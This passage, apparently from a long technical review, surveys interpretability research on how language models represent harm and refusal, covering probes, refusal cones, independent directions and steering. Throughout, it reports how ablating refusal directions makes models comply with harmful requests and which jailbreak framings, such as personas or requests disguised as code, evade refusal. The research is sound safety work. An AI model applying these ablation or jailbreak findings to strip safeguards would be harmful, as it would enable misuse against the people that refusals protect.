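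At the request's last token, the old probes still separated harmful from harmless requests in every model, with an AUC of at least 0.9987. At the prompt's last token, the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The harmful requests that the weakened models answered had moved further toward the harmless average than those they still refused. On a scale where the original harmless average is 0 and the harmful average is 1, the answered requests scored 0.39 at the prompt's last token and the refused ones 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered requests scored 0.95.

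Cao and colleagues also tried harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. The probes at the end of the prompt flagged 47 to 83% of these, while the probes at the end of the request flagged only 1 to 6%. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with refused harmless requests. However, the probes at the end of the request flagged only 27 to 51% of harmful requests from new sources, so some of their near-perfect accuracy comes from testing on familiar data, a common weakness of harm probes. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and their results don't establish that the model uses the signal that survives.

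### Two concepts or two tokens?

Nearly all of this evidence could also fit a single concept. The harmfulness and refusal directions are computed from much the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, but at different tokens. A single concept may well have different directions at different tokens, so a cosine of 0.1 between the two directions doesn't prove that they represent different concepts.

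A fair test of whether harm and refusal have separate directions reads both at the same token but computes them from different contrasts. Reblitz-Richardson read both at the instruction token in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and found a cosine similarity of 0.977 between them. But the harmful prompts were mostly the ones the model refused, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts overlapped with the contrast between refused and answered ones, and the two directions were bound to be nearly identical.

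Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, come closest to this by measuring activations while the model writes its reply. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers to those requests (which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction), and answers to benign requests. Before scaling to unit length, their two directions are

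$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful answer}} - \bar h_{\text{benign answer}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful answer}}.$$

At layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular, the model's activations would have the same average projection onto the harm direction whether it refused or gave a harmful answer. The table at the start of this section shows the exactly perpendicular case, with $(3,0,0)$ for harm and $(0,4,0)$ for refusal.

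At the same layer, the harm directions from the prompt and the reply align with each other, and so do the two refusal directions. We would have no reason to expect this match by concept if only the token mattered. The evidence is weaker for the refusal direction in the reply, because refusals and harmful answers use different words, and some of the difference between their activations may just reflect the wording.

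The separation also depends on depth. Around layer 12, all four directions nearly coincide. They are read at the same two prompt tokens there as at layer 27, so reading at different tokens doesn't by itself produce different directions. Perhaps the middle layers pass a harm signal to both tokens and later layers convert it into a decision at the second token, but cosines alone can't confirm this. Chua and colleagues found the four-direction structure in five model families.

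They then projected successful jailbreaks onto the prompt-side directions at layer 27. Prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted persona scored high on harm and low on refusal. Requests that another model had reworded until they worked scored low on harm and high on refusal. Requests disguised as programming tasks scored low on both. So either score can be high while the other is low. But the reworded requests are hard to reconcile with the usual account of the refusal direction, because the model complied with them despite their high refusal scores. Once the model was writing its reply, the persona and reworded prompts scored high on both directions, like ordinary harmful content.

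HARC is a training method that teaches a model to activate the harm and refusal directions together on harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 9% and over-refusal on the XSTest benchmark from 11% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut the jailbreaks' success rate to 16% but raised over-refusal to 24%. After HARC training, harmful requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 29% of the time. This may be because they activate the harm direction only weakly, which leaves the training little to connect to refusal.

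Reblitz-Richardson compares two directions at a single token of the prompt. One separates requests that the model refuses from those it answers, and the other separates scenarios that it goes on to approve of from those it disapproves of. The cosine between them was 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. But activations at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions can have cosines of 0.4 or 0.5. The test can therefore exclude a strong overlap between refusal and moral judgement but not a moderate one. Moral judgement is also a broader concept than harm.

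A model that represents harm and refusal separately may still use its judgement of harm to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping only the harm direction reproduced 33% of the full swap's effect on refusal. Swapping 16 directions of general moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal and 66% of the effect on moral judgement. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends more on harm than on general moral content, but with only 42 pairs, the gap between the effects on refusal and moral judgement is not statistically clear. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping moral content affected refusal and moral judgement about equally (85% and 79%).

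*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports weak cosine similarity, in multi-turn conversations, between harmfulness directions and directions that separate successful from failed attacks. The harmfulness directions come from instruction tokens and the others from later tokens, so a sceptic could again object that the difference in token position explains the weak similarity.

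### Is harm itself one direction?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that harmfulness directions differ from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reached a seemingly different conclusion about harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons, then used singular value decomposition to measure how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors span. This method finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' total squared length, then the next best perpendicular direction, and so on. In every layer but one, the first direction accounted for at least 95% of this total.

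This is weaker evidence for a single harm direction than it looks. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, with ten everyday Alpaca prompts as the safe baseline. Anything distinctive about those Alpaca prompts, such as their topics or style, can influence all 55 vectors. A shared component also easily dominates this measure. If every vector had a shared part of length 5 and its own perpendicular part of length 1, the shared direction would account for at least $25/26$, or 96%, of the squared length. The set would count as one-dimensional at the 95% level even though all 55 kinds of harm had distinct directions.

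In their next experiment, however, Shah and colleagues ablated each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so no single dimension holds all the readable information about any of these harms. The exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* likewise reports that kinds of harm in the OLMo model share a structured space rather than converging on one direction.

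The interventions do little to settle the question. When Shah and colleagues ablated the dominant direction in Llama, the share of safe replies to harmful requests rose from 89% to 91%, and ablating all 55 directions had the same effect. Subtracting a multiple of the dominant direction had a larger effect, cutting an automated jailbreak's success rate from 94% to 50%, but in Qwen2-7B the rate stayed at 100%.

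The Llama result is also puzzling. Subtracting harmfulness made a model judge a harmful request harmless in the follow-up-question test, so it should increase compliance, not reduce it. Singular value decomposition leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, so the subtraction may have moved activations towards harm. Or this direction may track something other than the model's judgement of the request.

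### Recognising that a task is impossible

A model can also have reason to refuse a harmless question, for example when the question has no valid answer. The cotangent of $-540^\circ$ is undefined, but models often answer questions like this anyway. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, investigated whether models fail to recognise that such questions are impossible or recognise it and still answer. They compared answerable and impossible maths and code questions in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

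The recognition direction is a difference-in-means computed after removing the 100 directions along which activations for answerable questions vary most. It separated impossible from answerable questions with an average AUC of 0.939, before the model had written anything. Its cosine with the safety-refusal direction averaged 0.087, with a maximum of 0.130.

The measured overlap depends on that first step. With the full activations, the average cosine was 0.240 and the highest was 0.781. Du and Hu attribute most of this larger overlap to features that both kinds of question share, such as topic and format, and they may be right. But the model's later layers receive the full activation, not the reduced one. The safety-refusal direction alone distinguished answerable from impossible maths questions with an average AUC of 0.834, so it carries some information about whether a question is impossible.

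The confound from the start of this section also applies here. Du and Hu's safety-refusal direction contrasts harmful and harmless prompts, so it might be perpendicular to the recognition direction simply because an undefined cotangent isn't harmful. To check this, they built a third direction from impossible questions alone, contrasting replies that pointed out the problem with replies that answered anyway. Its average cosine was 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction. So pointing out that a question is invalid seems to involve a different direction from refusing a harmful request, and other kinds of refusal may involve different directions too.

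Steering suggests that models can act on the recognition direction. In Mistral-7B, adding it made the model treat valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it did the reverse. These effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of random directions. Results in three other models were less consistent, and in Qwen3-14B steering failed on maths in both directions. Even when steering worked, the models hardly ever used phrases such as "I cannot". The cosine was also low before chat training, differing by only 0.037 on average between six base models and their chat versions. So a model can have a readable and usable signal that it shouldn't answer without that signal triggering a refusal, just as it can detect harm in a request and still comply.

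### One linear concept replaced by two

This evidence is compatible with models representing both harm and refusal linearly. Researchers found both directions by subtracting average activations, a linear probe can detect harm even in models that have largely stopped refusing, and adding a fixed vector changes at least some models' judgements. But the evidence counts against treating harm and refusal as one concept. A projection onto the refusal direction does not reliably measure whether the model considers a request harmful, and "safety" needs at least two dimensions, possibly more if different kinds of harm have their own directions.

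The same evidence can't establish that either concept is purely linear, because averages, cosines and linear probes can only detect directions. Cao and colleagues also included a small nonlinear probe. At the end of the prompt, in models whose refusals had weakened, it kept 51% of its original separation, compared with 38% for the linear probe. A shift in the direction during fine-tuning could explain the linear probe's larger drop without any curved structure, because a new linear probe trained on each fine-tuned model reached 67%.

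## Is refusal controlled by one direction or several?

The difference-in-means method subtracts average activations, which yields exactly one vector for each layer and token. If a model had a second refusal direction at the same place, this method couldn't find it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) therefore searched activation space directly for directions that control refusal. Pan and colleagues instead examined how safety training changes a model's activations. Both groups found several directions, but it is less clear whether these correspond to several mechanisms.

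### Searching for directions by their effects

Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction to have two properties. The first is monotonic scaling, which means that adding a larger multiple of the direction makes the model more likely to refuse. The second is surgical ablation, which means that removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

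Arditi and colleagues used similar conditions to choose among vectors they had already computed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one of those vectors meets the conditions. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for a vector with the two properties, starting from a random vector and adjusting it in small steps. They tested seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the direction they found removed refusals about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and lowered truthfulness scores less.

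They then searched for whole regions in which every direction has both properties. Take $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$. The set

$$\mathcal{R}_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

contains every mixture of them with non-negative weights. Wollschläger and colleagues call it a concept cone if all its directions control the same concept. In the three-number model, the cone between $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ includes $(0.6,0.8,0)$ but not $(0.8,-0.6,0)$. The definition excludes negative weights because a direction that subtracts one of the vectors could weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

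To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Higher-dimensional cones work less well, however, because ablating a sampled direction more often leaves most refusals in place. The vectors $b_i$, which lie at the edges of the cone, tend to fail first. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions perform much worse at five dimensions.

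Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this decline is faster in small models than in large ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a larger residual stream has room for more distinct refusal directions. Its activations have 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest one. The cones also worked better for causing refusals than for removing them. Siu and colleagues found the opposite in the largest Llama and Qwen models, so neither result is likely to hold for refusal in general.

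Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether different directions in a cone have different effects. They ablated several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone, one at a time, and kept the most effective one for each request. When the number of tries was small, this removed more refusals than ablating a single direction and randomly sampling the same number of replies. With many tries, random variation between replies mattered more than the choice of direction. The benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

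### A model with one decision can have a cone

A model that refuses on the basis of a single number can still have a cone, so a five-dimensional cone does not show that refusal depends on five quantities. Suppose the third number in the three-number model is 5 instead of 1, so the harmful average is $(7,8,5)$ and the harmless average is $(4,4,5)$. The later layers add the three numbers, and the model refuses if the sum exceeds 17. The sum is 20 for the harmful average and 13 for the harmless one.

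| Direction | Harmful sum after ablation | Harmless sum after adding 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | 13 | 18 |
| $(0,1,0)$ | 12 | 18 |
| $(0,0,1)$ | 15 | 18 |

Ablating any of the three directions makes the model answer the harmful request, and adding any of them makes it refuse the harmless one. Every mixture of them with non-negative weights has the same effects. This model therefore has a three-dimensional refusal cone, although its decision depends on one weighted sum.

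The third direction is a particular problem for the search. The third number is 5 for both harmful and harmless requests, so this direction carries no information about harm, yet it can still control refusal, as in an earlier example. It is also perpendicular to the difference-in-means, $(3,4,0)$. A direction can therefore control refusal and be perpendicular to the usual refusal direction without belonging to a separate mechanism.

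The example also suggests why the weakest directions become less effective as cones grow. Ablating any one direction must remove enough of the sum to bring it below the threshold, but perpendicular directions share a limited total, so each can contribute less as more are added. If different requests reach the threshold through different numbers, the most effective direction will vary too, as it did in Gemma 2 2B.

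### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

Ablating one direction can change the projection onto a perpendicular direction in later layers. Researchers often treat perpendicular directions as independent because ablating one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at the point of ablation. If a later layer of the original three-number model adds half of the first number to the second, the harmful average $(7,8,1)$ becomes $(7,11.5,1)$. If we ablate the first number before this layer, the second stays at 8, so ablating the first direction has weakened the second.

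Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ran harmful requests through the model. Ablating either direction reduced the activations' cosine similarity with the other in later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* gives a related example. Steering towards a compliant persona suppresses refusal even though the persona direction is far from opposite to the refusal direction, so direct cancellation can't explain this.

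This led Wollschläger and colleagues to propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ considered,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\big),$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when $\mu$ is absent from that layer and all earlier ones. In words, ablating either direction must not change how strongly activations express the other. In practice the search only approximates this equality, and it covers the first 90% of the layers.

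The researchers found such directions one at a time. They began with one independent of the difference-in-means direction, then looked for another independent of both, and so on. Ablating any of them removed many more refusals than ablating a random vector, although the later ones tended to be less effective. This decline could mean that models have few independent refusal directions, or just that each new constraint makes the search harder.

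In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of the independent directions together also removed more refusals, though each one after the fourth added less. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain, so the improvement isn't simply a result of removing more from the activations. But it took four independent directions to do better than the difference-in-means direction alone, so that direction has a much larger effect on refusal than any one of them.

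Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms control refusal, but the additive effects of ablation support a slightly weaker claim, that several directions contribute separately to refusal. We would expect the same effects if all the contributions fed a single decision, as they do in the model that adds up three numbers. In that model, no number needs to affect another, and ablating two lowers the sum further than ablating one. For example, a request at $(12,8,5)$ has a sum of 25. Ablating the third number leaves 20, so the model still refuses, but ablating the second and third leaves 12, so it answers.

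### Does the model use these directions?

Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions on the same target outputs. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from capturing fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions of activation space might also control refusal. A search of this kind could also find too many directions, because it can select any direction that produces the desired behaviour, even if activations vary little along it in ordinary conversations.

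The researchers partly addressed this by showing that input text alone could reduce the expression of one independent direction. However, they had optimised the text for this purpose too, so ordinary requests may not differ from one another along that direction.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, provides a useful check because the method doesn't optimise the model's outputs. Winninger trained a nonlinear classifier to distinguish the activations of harmful requests from those of harmless requests on similar topics, in four languages. The directions of interest are those along which the classifier's score changes fastest. Winninger also repeated the cone search and compared how many harmful requests each model answered after ablation:

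| Model | Difference-in-means | Cone search, 1 direction | Cone search, 5 directions | Classifier, 1 direction | Classifier, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 67% | 72% | 77% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 80% | 76% | 79% | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 51% | 52% | 56% | 52% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7% | 23% | 34% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6% | not tested | not tested | 6% | 19% |

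In Qwen 3 8B, ablating the classifier's top five directions removed most refusals, which no method could do with one direction. Ablating up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rate of Qwen 3 8B or Qwen 3 14B. These results are the clearest evidence that one direction is not always enough. Five may not be enough for larger models, since ablating five directions removed few refusals from Qwen 3 14B. That model might use more directions, or the method might have failed to find the right ones.

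In the table, ablating five cone directions instead of one raised compliance by only 3 to 11 percentage points. These small gains suggest that the directions in a cone mostly influence refusal through the same mechanism. If each controlled a separate mechanism, ablating all five should raise compliance much more.

The classifier's directions have a different weakness, which is that most of them don't reliably cause refusal when added. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second did so for some requests but soon reduced the output to nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. The lesser directions therefore lack monotonic scaling and don't form a refusal cone as Wollschläger and colleagues define it. This asymmetry between removing and adding directions could arise if refusal requires several conditions at once, because removing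 one condition would block a refusal but supplying one wouldn't cause it. But then ablating the lesser directions without the first should also work well, and Winninger found that it worked much less well. Winninger leaves open whether the asymmetry is real or comes from an implementation error.

All these figures have some measurement uncertainty. Winninger used two language models to judge the replies, and they agreed only 84% of the time. Some replies are hard even for people to classify, such as one that agrees to a harmful request and then gives useless instructions. The uncertainty matters little for the jump from 20% to 73% in Qwen 3 8B, but it matters a lot for differences of a few points between methods.

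### What safety training changes

Pan and colleagues took a different approach, which doesn't require searching for directions that control refusal. They recorded activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after the safety training described earlier, at the position of the first token of the reply. For each layer, they then fitted an affine map, meaning a matrix $W$ and a fixed vector $b$, that predicts the new activation from the old one:

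$$x_{\text{after}}\approx W x_{\text{before}}+b .$$

If training changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector as it is, and $b$ would be zero. The matrix $W-I$ therefore describes how the change depends on the original activation. Suppose training makes the three-number model add twice its first number to its second, so $(7,8,1)$ becomes $(7,22,1)$ and $(4,4,1)$ becomes $(4,12,1)$. Then $W-I$ has a single non-zero entry, 2, which links the pattern $(1,0,0)$ in the old activation to a shift along $(0,1,0)$. If training instead raised the second number by 10 for every request, $b$ would be $(0,10,0)$ and $W-I$ would be zero.

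Singular value decomposition splits $W-I$ into perpendicular patterns of this kind, ordered by the size of the shift that each one triggers. Pan and colleagues call the space that these patterns span the safety residual space, and the first pattern its dominant direction. To estimate the number of dimensions that matter, they compute the effective rank, which is the smallest $k$ that satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2\;\ge\;\tau\,\big(\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2\big),$$

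where $\sigma_i$ is the size of the $i$-th shift and $\tau$ is a chosen share of the total, such as 95%.

After supervised training, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten of the model's 32 layers at every threshold the researchers chose. It then rose, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the final layer. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, the rank was still rising at the final layer. Pan and colleagues attribute this difference to the paired data, which encourage more varied outputs. That seems plausible, because the supervised examples required only a label of safe or unsafe. One dimension is enough to choose between two labels, so a rank of 1 at the final layer may reflect the training task more than the structure of refusal.

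In later layers, the dominant direction accurately predicts whether the trained model will refuse, and smaller directions also predict refusal. The best of the first 100 directions was nearly as accurate as a conventional refusal direction, despite being nearly perpendicular to it. Choosing the best of 100 inflates accuracy somewhat, but when the researchers made the same kind of choice among directions extracted from the trained model's activations themselves, those directions failed to predict refusal. The researchers infer that the conventional direction combines several safety features.

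Pan and colleagues interpreted each direction by tracing it back to the words that contributed most to it. At layer 14, the dominant direction responded mainly to the harmful subject of a request. The second responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene, and it slightly reduced the dominant direction at layer 25. The fifth responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and slightly increased the dominant direction. These interpretations are tentative because they come from a single handcrafted prompt.

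The evidence is better for the sixth direction, which responded to prompts that combine an imaginary scenario with a demand that the reply open agreeably. When this direction was ablated during generation, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks that uses this combination but still refused other kinds, so a small direction can affect refusal of one type of request without controlling refusal in general. Ablating the dominant direction at layer 25 removed the refusals that training had added.

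In another experiment, the researchers suppressed most of the smaller directions and left the dominant one in place. The model refused less often, even though the projection of its activations onto the dominant direction moved further from the average for benign requests. If refusal depended only on that distance, the model would have refused more often. However, the intervention may have pushed activations outside their normal range, where later layers might respond in ways that have little to do with ordinary refusal.

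The method captures only what the additional training adds, so it can miss directions the model already used. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused many plain harmful requests before this training, and a refusal direction that needed no adjustment would not appear in $W-I$. The role-play and hypothetical directions may be prominent partly because the additional training consisted largely of jailbreaks that use these framings.

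Second, Pan and colleagues treat the safety directions as linear and set aside the error of the affine fit. Suppose training raises the second number by the square of the first, and the first number is sometimes 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 3 or $-3$. The increase varies between 0 and 9, but the best-fitting slope is zero. $W-I$ is therefore zero, $b$ captures only the average increase, and the method misses the curved dependence. Pan and colleagues describe the residual space as approximately linear with a low rank. The effective rank supports the claim that the space is low-dimensional, but it can't be used to test whether the change is linear, because it measures only the part that a linear map can describe.

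### Several inputs to one decision

The experiments so far show that several directions influence refusal. Whether these directions act through separate mechanisms depends on what later layers do with them. Pan and colleagues found that directions in the early layers draw on several directions in the layer before, while in most other layers each direction mainly carries forward the matching one from the previous layer. After layer 15, predictions of refusal stop getting more accurate but become more confident. This is what we would expect if early layers gathered several signals and later layers strengthened the result.

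Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested more directly whether different refusal vectors act through the same parts of a model. They compared the difference-in-means vector with vectors from two training methods in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they identified a circuit, the set of connections between the model's components that carries the steering effect to the output. In Gemma, about 900 of the 8,790 connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect.

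The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and the circuit for one vector could carry most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect. The vectors therefore point in considerably different directions but act through nearly the same later computation. However, Cheng and colleagues applied all three at the same layer. Even a cosine of 0.10 is also more than two random directions in such a large space would usually have, so a shared component could be responsible for much of the overlap. They also didn't test directions from a refusal cone or representationally independent ones, for which a shared circuit would be more surprising.

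We should expect different vectors to sometimes have the same effect on a model's output. Adding a small vector $v$ to an activation changes the output scores by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If $Jv_0=0$ for some nonzero vector $v_0$, then adding $v$ has approximately the same effect as adding $v+v_0$. Even perpendicular vectors, whose cosine similarity is 0, can have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the activation's first number, adding $(1,1,0)$ has the same effect as adding $(1,-1,0)$.

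In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument to conclude that a model's behaviour under steering can't identify a unique direction. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector barely changed the results for traits such as politeness and formality. This is only modest support, because the added vectors had length 1, which may be too short to matter, and the experiments didn't test refusal. The argument still applies to refusal, so counting perpendicular steering vectors is a poor way to count mechanisms.

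*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, but that adding any one of them has about the same effect on how often a model refuses.

It is therefore too strong to say that the activations leading to refusal are one-dimensional. Several directions can change refusal, some add to each other's effects, and in Qwen 3 8B no single direction that Winninger tested removes most refusals. These results don't require curved structure, because every direction in these experiments is linear. The directions probably converge on a shared later computation, which could be close to one-dimensional. Repeating the circuit comparison with representationally independent directions would test whether they converge, since separate mechanisms should produce circuits that overlap much less.

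## Do different kinds of refusal use different directions?

Almost all the refusals described so far were responses to harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests that leave out necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or look harmful but aren't. If a single mechanism produces all these refusals, a direction found using one kind should also control the others.

### Eleven sets of prompts

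Joad and colleagues tested this in the chat models Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. They built 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks. Seven involve safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests the model can't properly fulfil: incomplete requests, indeterminate ones, "unsupported" ones such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" ones that treat the model as a person. For each set, the researchers computed the difference-in-means between 32 prompts the model refused and 32 harmless prompts it answered.

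The paper gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions in Gemma, but of the 55 pairs it lists, 18 are in that range, 26 are above it and 11 are below. The highest similarity is 0.92, between the directions for hate speech and crime. The average is 0.71 among the seven safety directions, 0.64 among the four directions from unanswerable requests, and 0.42 between the two groups. The directions are therefore distinct, but most overlap considerably.

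One of the seven safety sets comes from the XSTest benchmark. According to the appendix, the refused prompts in this set are XSTest's unsafe ones, so the resulting direction contrasts harmful with harmless requests, as the other safety directions do. The paper nevertheless presents it as an over-refusal direction.

### Do the angles come from noise or from the prompts?

An average over 32 prompts depends partly on which prompts the researchers drew, and this noise lowers the cosine between any two directions. To measure the noise, Joad and colleagues drew repeated samples from each category. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. These figures somewhat overstate the directions' stability, because samples from small categories overlap. The advice set, for example, has only 48 refused prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 16.

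A better check used samples that didn't overlap, drawn from a pool of 11,872 refused harmful prompts. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.96 with their noise-free versions, and the noise is independent, then

$$\cos_{\text{measured}}\approx 0.96\times 0.96\times\cos_{\text{true}}\approx 0.92\,\cos_{\text{true}},$$

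so a true cosine of 0.50 would come out as 0.46. Noise from small samples explains little of the angles.

Repeated sampling can't detect a consistent difference in content. If most unsupported requests mention images or audio, every sample will produce a direction that partly represents images and audio. Joad and colleagues found that each set covers many subject areas, so subject alone doesn't separate the sets. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then steered Gemma with the resulting directions. Rewriting harmful requests as requests beyond the model's abilities raised refusals citing those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two similar rewrites had no such effect, and three reverse rewrites had small effects. Rewriting also changes what the prompt asks for, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the request from the refusal.

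Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the wording much more closely. They wrote 213 groups of four similar prompts. In one group, the prompts ask for the phone numbers of a fictional character, a private individual, a public library and an apartment building's management office. The models refuse the request about the fictional character for lack of knowledge and the one about the private individual for safety, and they answer the other two. Subtracting the activations for the matching answered prompts from those for the refused prompts gives one direction for each kind of refusal.

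The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they align best, in three chat models and in versions of them with extra refusal training. The cosine was 0.78 and 0.72 in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-2-9B it was 0.71, whereas the average between safety and unanswerable requests in the same model was 0.42 when the prompts weren't matched. Much of the angle between the 11 directions therefore probably reflects the content of the prompts. The matched figures may be somewhat too high, because they come from the layer with the closest alignment. In the phone number example, both refused prompts also name an individual and both answered ones name an institution, so part of the shared direction could represent that difference.

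A linear probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals depend more on the component that both kinds share. Another possible explanation is that the knowledge probe mostly detects unfamiliar names, which would not help it recognise a request for a private individual's phone number.

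### Is refusal a single control knob?

Joad and colleagues then added each of the 11 directions while the models processed 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each kind. They report that every direction produces nearly the same trade-off between justified refusals and over-refusals, so steering works like a "single control knob".

The main results are a weak test of whether different kinds of refusal use different directions. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on harmless ones, and any two directions look alike when the model refuses nearly everything. In Qwen, adding the direction from incomplete requests failed to control refusal, leaving the rates for both harmful and harmless prompts close to 50%.

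Weaker steering, which the paper reports in an appendix, reveals clearer differences. These are the results for Gemma:

| Length of the added vector | Directions | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Safety and policy | 93–97% | 21–29% |
| 10 | Unanswerable requests | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 30 | Safety and policy | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| 30 | Unanswerable requests | 91–96% | 38–40% |
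| 60 | Safety and policy | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| 60 | Unanswerable requests | 94–100% | 47–71% |

At a length of 30, the safety directions caused far more over-refusal than the directions from unanswerable requests, which had to be roughly twice as long to have a similar effect. Their overlap with the safety directions could explain this effect. For example, the humanizing direction has a cosine of 0.41 with the crime direction, so adding 60 units along it also moves the activation about 25 units along the crime direction. Adding those 60 units made Gemma refuse 66% of harmless prompts, the same share as adding 30 units of the crime direction. The directions may therefore share one component that causes refusal, but in different amounts. Steering with what is left of each direction after removing that component would test this.

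The Gemma figures provide little evidence about whether some directions are more selective, because refusals of harmful prompts were already near their maximum at the weakest setting. Over-refusal at that setting was also below the unmodified model's 50%. Steering towards refusal would be expected to increase over-refusal, so the researchers may have scored the two conditions differently.

Llama's results at low strength are more useful. Without steering, it refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones in this part of the study. Adding a vector of length 1 along a safety direction raised refusals by 12 to 16 points on harmful prompts and 4 to 7 points on harmless ones. The direction from incomplete requests raised them by 2 points on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones. So the safety directions seem more selective for harmful prompts, although 100 prompts of each kind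 are too few to establish differences of a few points.

### Why adding a direction can work when removing it does not

The ablation results are harder to interpret. In the main text, Joad and colleagues report that ablating a single safety-derived direction removes most safety refusals but leaves roughly 30 to 50% of refusals of unanswerable requests. In their comparison of all 11 directions, however, ablating the one from their general set of harmful requests made Gemma answer only 1.8% of the prompts it had refused, Qwen 12.5% and Llama 14.1%. Both are supposedly safety directions, so the outcome must depend heavily on how the researchers chose the prompts.

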